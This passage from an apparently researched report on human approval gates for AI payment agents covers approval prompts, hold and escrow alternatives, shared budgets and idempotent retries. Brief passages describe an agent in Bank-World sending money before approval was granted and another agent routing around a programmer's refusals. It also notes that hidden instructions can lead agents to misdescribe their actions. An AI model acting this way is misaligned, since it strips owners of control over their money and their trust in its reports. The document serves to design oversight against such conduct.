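|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Stating the consequence probably helped too, but the last difference could be chance. Real reviewers would also face far fewer bad actions than these volunteers did, which makes it harder to stay alert.

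A slower prompt can still be worthwhile. Moving from the short description to the stated consequence raises h from 0.45 to 0.758, while the extra 17 seconds cost about 14 cents for someone who earns 30 euros an hour. Because each prompt is more effective, the threshold for an instant transfer falls from 483 to 303 euros with the other values unchanged, and the gate prompts more often. Refusing a legitimate payment also makes the payee wait, and a developer should include the cost of that delay in c.

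For the 5,000-euro invoice, a useful prompt would show the following.

| Item | What the owner sees | Where the gate gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Amount and method | 5,000 euros by instant transfer | The bank's software |
| Payee | The supplier's name, with a warning that it does not match the account | Verification of payee |
| Original request | "Pay the supplier's invoice" | The owner's own words |
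| Deadline for withdrawal | None once the bank has the order | Payments law and the bank's terms |
| Chance of recovery | Low, because the payee can refuse | The rulebook and any records of past recalls |
| Safer option | Schedule it for Friday and cancel free of charge until the end of Thursday | The bank's terms |

For the chance of recovering a payment, "low, because the payee can refuse" is a better description than "20%" unless the bank has records to support the number. If the owner can still withdraw the payment, the prompt should give the deadline as a date and time.

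AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends including the agent's reasoning in the approval prompt. Hossain and colleagues instead take the facts from a separate record, because an agent that has followed a hidden instruction may describe its action misleadingly. The prompt can include both if it keeps the agent's explanation separate from the bank's facts.

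The approval must cover only the payment the person saw. In *Bank-World* (2026), a set of simulated banking tasks, an agent had approval to transfer 43,650 dollars and then found evidence that the right amount was 51,800. It requested a new approval but sent the larger sum about three minutes before the manager granted the request. The amount was correct, but the agent did not yet have authority to send it. The payment software should have compared the transfer with the existing approval and refused to send the money.

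A refusal also needs a clear scope. One programmer in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, and the agent then stopped asking and carried on another way. If an owner refuses an instant transfer to a suspicious account, the agent should not send the money there by card instead. The prompt could offer separate buttons for "not by this method" and "do not pay this account".

The gate also needs a rule for when nobody answers an approval request. AWS suggests passing the request to a second reviewer or falling back on a safe default. For a new payment, the safe default is usually to wait. For a recall an hour before its deadline, it may be to send the recall request, because the owner can withdraw it later but cannot send one after the deadline.

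### Alternatives to asking

Waghmare and Sufi found that a gate that requires approval for every hard-to-reverse action may interrupt as often as one that requires approval for every change. An agent can sometimes reduce the expected loss without asking for approval, though the payee may bear part of the cost.

| Alternative | Cost to the owner | Effect on the payee |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the payment until just before it becomes irrevocable | Checking the pending payments, and losing any discount for paying early | None if the money arrives by the due date |
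| Choose a method the payer can reverse | Possibly a higher price | Higher fees, and weeks of uncertainty about keeping the money |
| Send a small test payment | A second fee and a wait | Has to confirm the test, and gets the rest later |
| Use escrow | Money tied up, and possibly a fee | Can see the money but cannot spend it |
| Approve a budget or batch in advance | Setting it up, and losing some useful purchases | Waits if a payment falls outside the approval |

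Holding is the cheapest option for an invoice that is not yet due. The owner can cancel a scheduled transfer without anyone's consent, so R is close to 1 and k is close to zero. But D counts only the mistakes caught during the hold. An owner who checks pending payments once a week will catch about 43% of mistakes during a three-day hold, which gives a threshold of 583 euros instead of 359. T2S lets brokers hold securities deliveries in a similar way.

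A hold that runs past the due date is expensive. A supplier that borrows at 10% a year pays about 1.37 euros a day to cover a late payment of 5,000 euros. EU law also lets the supplier charge a business that pays late at least 40 euros, which is 20 times the assumed cost of a pause, plus interest.

Switching to a card is harder to justify. Using the earlier values, the expected loss on a 1,000-euro purchase with no pause is 9.10 euros by instant transfer and 2.98 euros by card. The card lowers the expected loss by 6.12 euros, but a 2% fee would cost the seller 20 euros. If the seller passes that fee on to the buyer, the card isn't worth using for this purpose unless the agent is unusually error-prone or the seller may not deliver.

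A test payment lowers p. fintechpov's *Authorizing AI Agents on Payment Rails That Don't Forgive* describes an agent that sends USDC to the right address on the wrong blockchain, where the recipient cannot use it. The usual checks pass because the address is on the approved list and a simulated transfer succeeds. A one-dollar test would reveal the problem if the recipient had to confirm receipt through a trusted channel, such as a phone number from an old invoice. Without confirmation, the agent would stop.

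The test payment would not catch a wrong amount or a purchase the owner never wanted. A thief who sent a forged invoice would confirm that the dollar had arrived, so the agent must not use the contact details on that invoice to confirm receipt. Tests also make no sense for payments of a few cents. For those, fintechpov suggests that the agent check what it received for the last payment before making the next, because it could otherwise buy stale data a thousand times.

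Escrow can hold back the doubtful part of a payment while the rest settles. *Compliance-Aware Agentic Payments on Stablecoin Rails* (2026) gives the example of a payment too large to go through without proof of where the buyer's money came from. The seller receives part of the payment immediately, and a contract holds the rest until the buyer provides the proof.

Approving payments in advance lets the owner consider them at a calmer moment. Under *ActWithin* (2026), the payer approves a batch that fixes the account, currency, recipient, amount and reference of each payment. The batch can also allow a limited number of specified replacements, such as a supplier's second account. Software then checks each payment against the batch without asking again. This works well for a monthly payroll but badly for shopping, where nobody knows the seller or the price beforehand.

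A shared budget is more flexible. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) simulates 50 purchasing agents at a company willing to risk 250,000 dollars a day. Each agent may spend up to 50,000 dollars per order. When a warning of rising prices makes them all buy at once, every order passes its own check, but together the orders exceed the company's limit in all 300 runs, averaging 2.4 times the limit. With 1,000 agents, the total is 48 times the limit.

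Mohammadi and Bindschaedler charge each purchase to a shared budget before it goes ahead. The charge is a pessimistic estimate of the loss likely to remain after recovery, much like L(1 − DR). In the simulation, purchases lose 25% of their value on average after recovery, and the budget charges 52%. No run exceeded the limit, but only 14% of the purchases prompted by the warning went through, and some of the others were presumably sensible. The limit also fails if the charges are too low, for example because someone has recorded nonrefundable orders as refundable.

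### After a timeout, check before retrying

An agent can lose money by sending an approved payment twice. Suppose the agent submits the 5,000-euro transfer and the connection drops before the bank replies. The agent sees an error, but the bank may have executed the order. Trying again could send another 5,000 euros, and the owner would have to rely on a recall to get the second payment back.

In August 2026, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana tested a remedy in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*. After an unclear result, their software checks whether the action has already taken effect and retries only if the check shows that it has not. If the check is inconclusive, the software waits and checks again.

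The 300 simulations used a small Google model on two office tasks. One was to activate a customer's account and send a single welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. The comparison agent retried after errors without checking. At the highest fault level, 35% of calls could time out after the system had received them, and other faults included updates that were slow to appear.

| Task and fault level | Runs with duplicates, retrying without a check | Runs with duplicates, checking first |
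|---|---|---|
| Customer, low | 20% | 0% |
| Customer, medium | 44% | 16% |
| Customer, high | 72% | 20% |
| Invoice, low | 32% | 0% |
| Invoice, medium | 52% | 16% |
| Invoice, high | 76% | 20% |

At the highest fault level, checking first also raised the success rate on the customer task from 64% to 100%. Each percentage comes from only 25 runs, and the researchers wrote the checks by hand for two simulated tasks, so the size of the benefit could be quite different at a real bank. The finding that checking helps is still convincing, because blind retries after a lost reply are bound to produce duplicates.

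In a separate test at the medium fault level, a version that checked but never retried did about as well as the full method. It succeeded in about 80% of runs and produced duplicates in 20%, compared with 72% and 28% for the full method. For large payments, this favours having the agent stop after the check and tell the owner, because a late payment is usually easier to fix than a duplicate.

Duplicates in 20% of runs would still be far too many for payments. A check can fail if the bank's transaction list does not yet show a transfer the bank has already made. A stronger protection is an idempotency key, a label that the agent attaches to the payment so that the bank ignores any repeat with the same label. Mansoor and colleagues also used such keys, but the keys protect the owner only if the bank supports them.

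AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP04 Implement idempotent task execution patterns* recommends computing the idempotency key from the details of the operation, so that every retry produces the same key. If those details include the time, an agent that restarts may generate a new key and pay twice. If they include only the payee and the amount, the bank may ignore the payment for a second, genuine invoice for the same sum. Adding the invoice number to the payee and amount avoids both problems.
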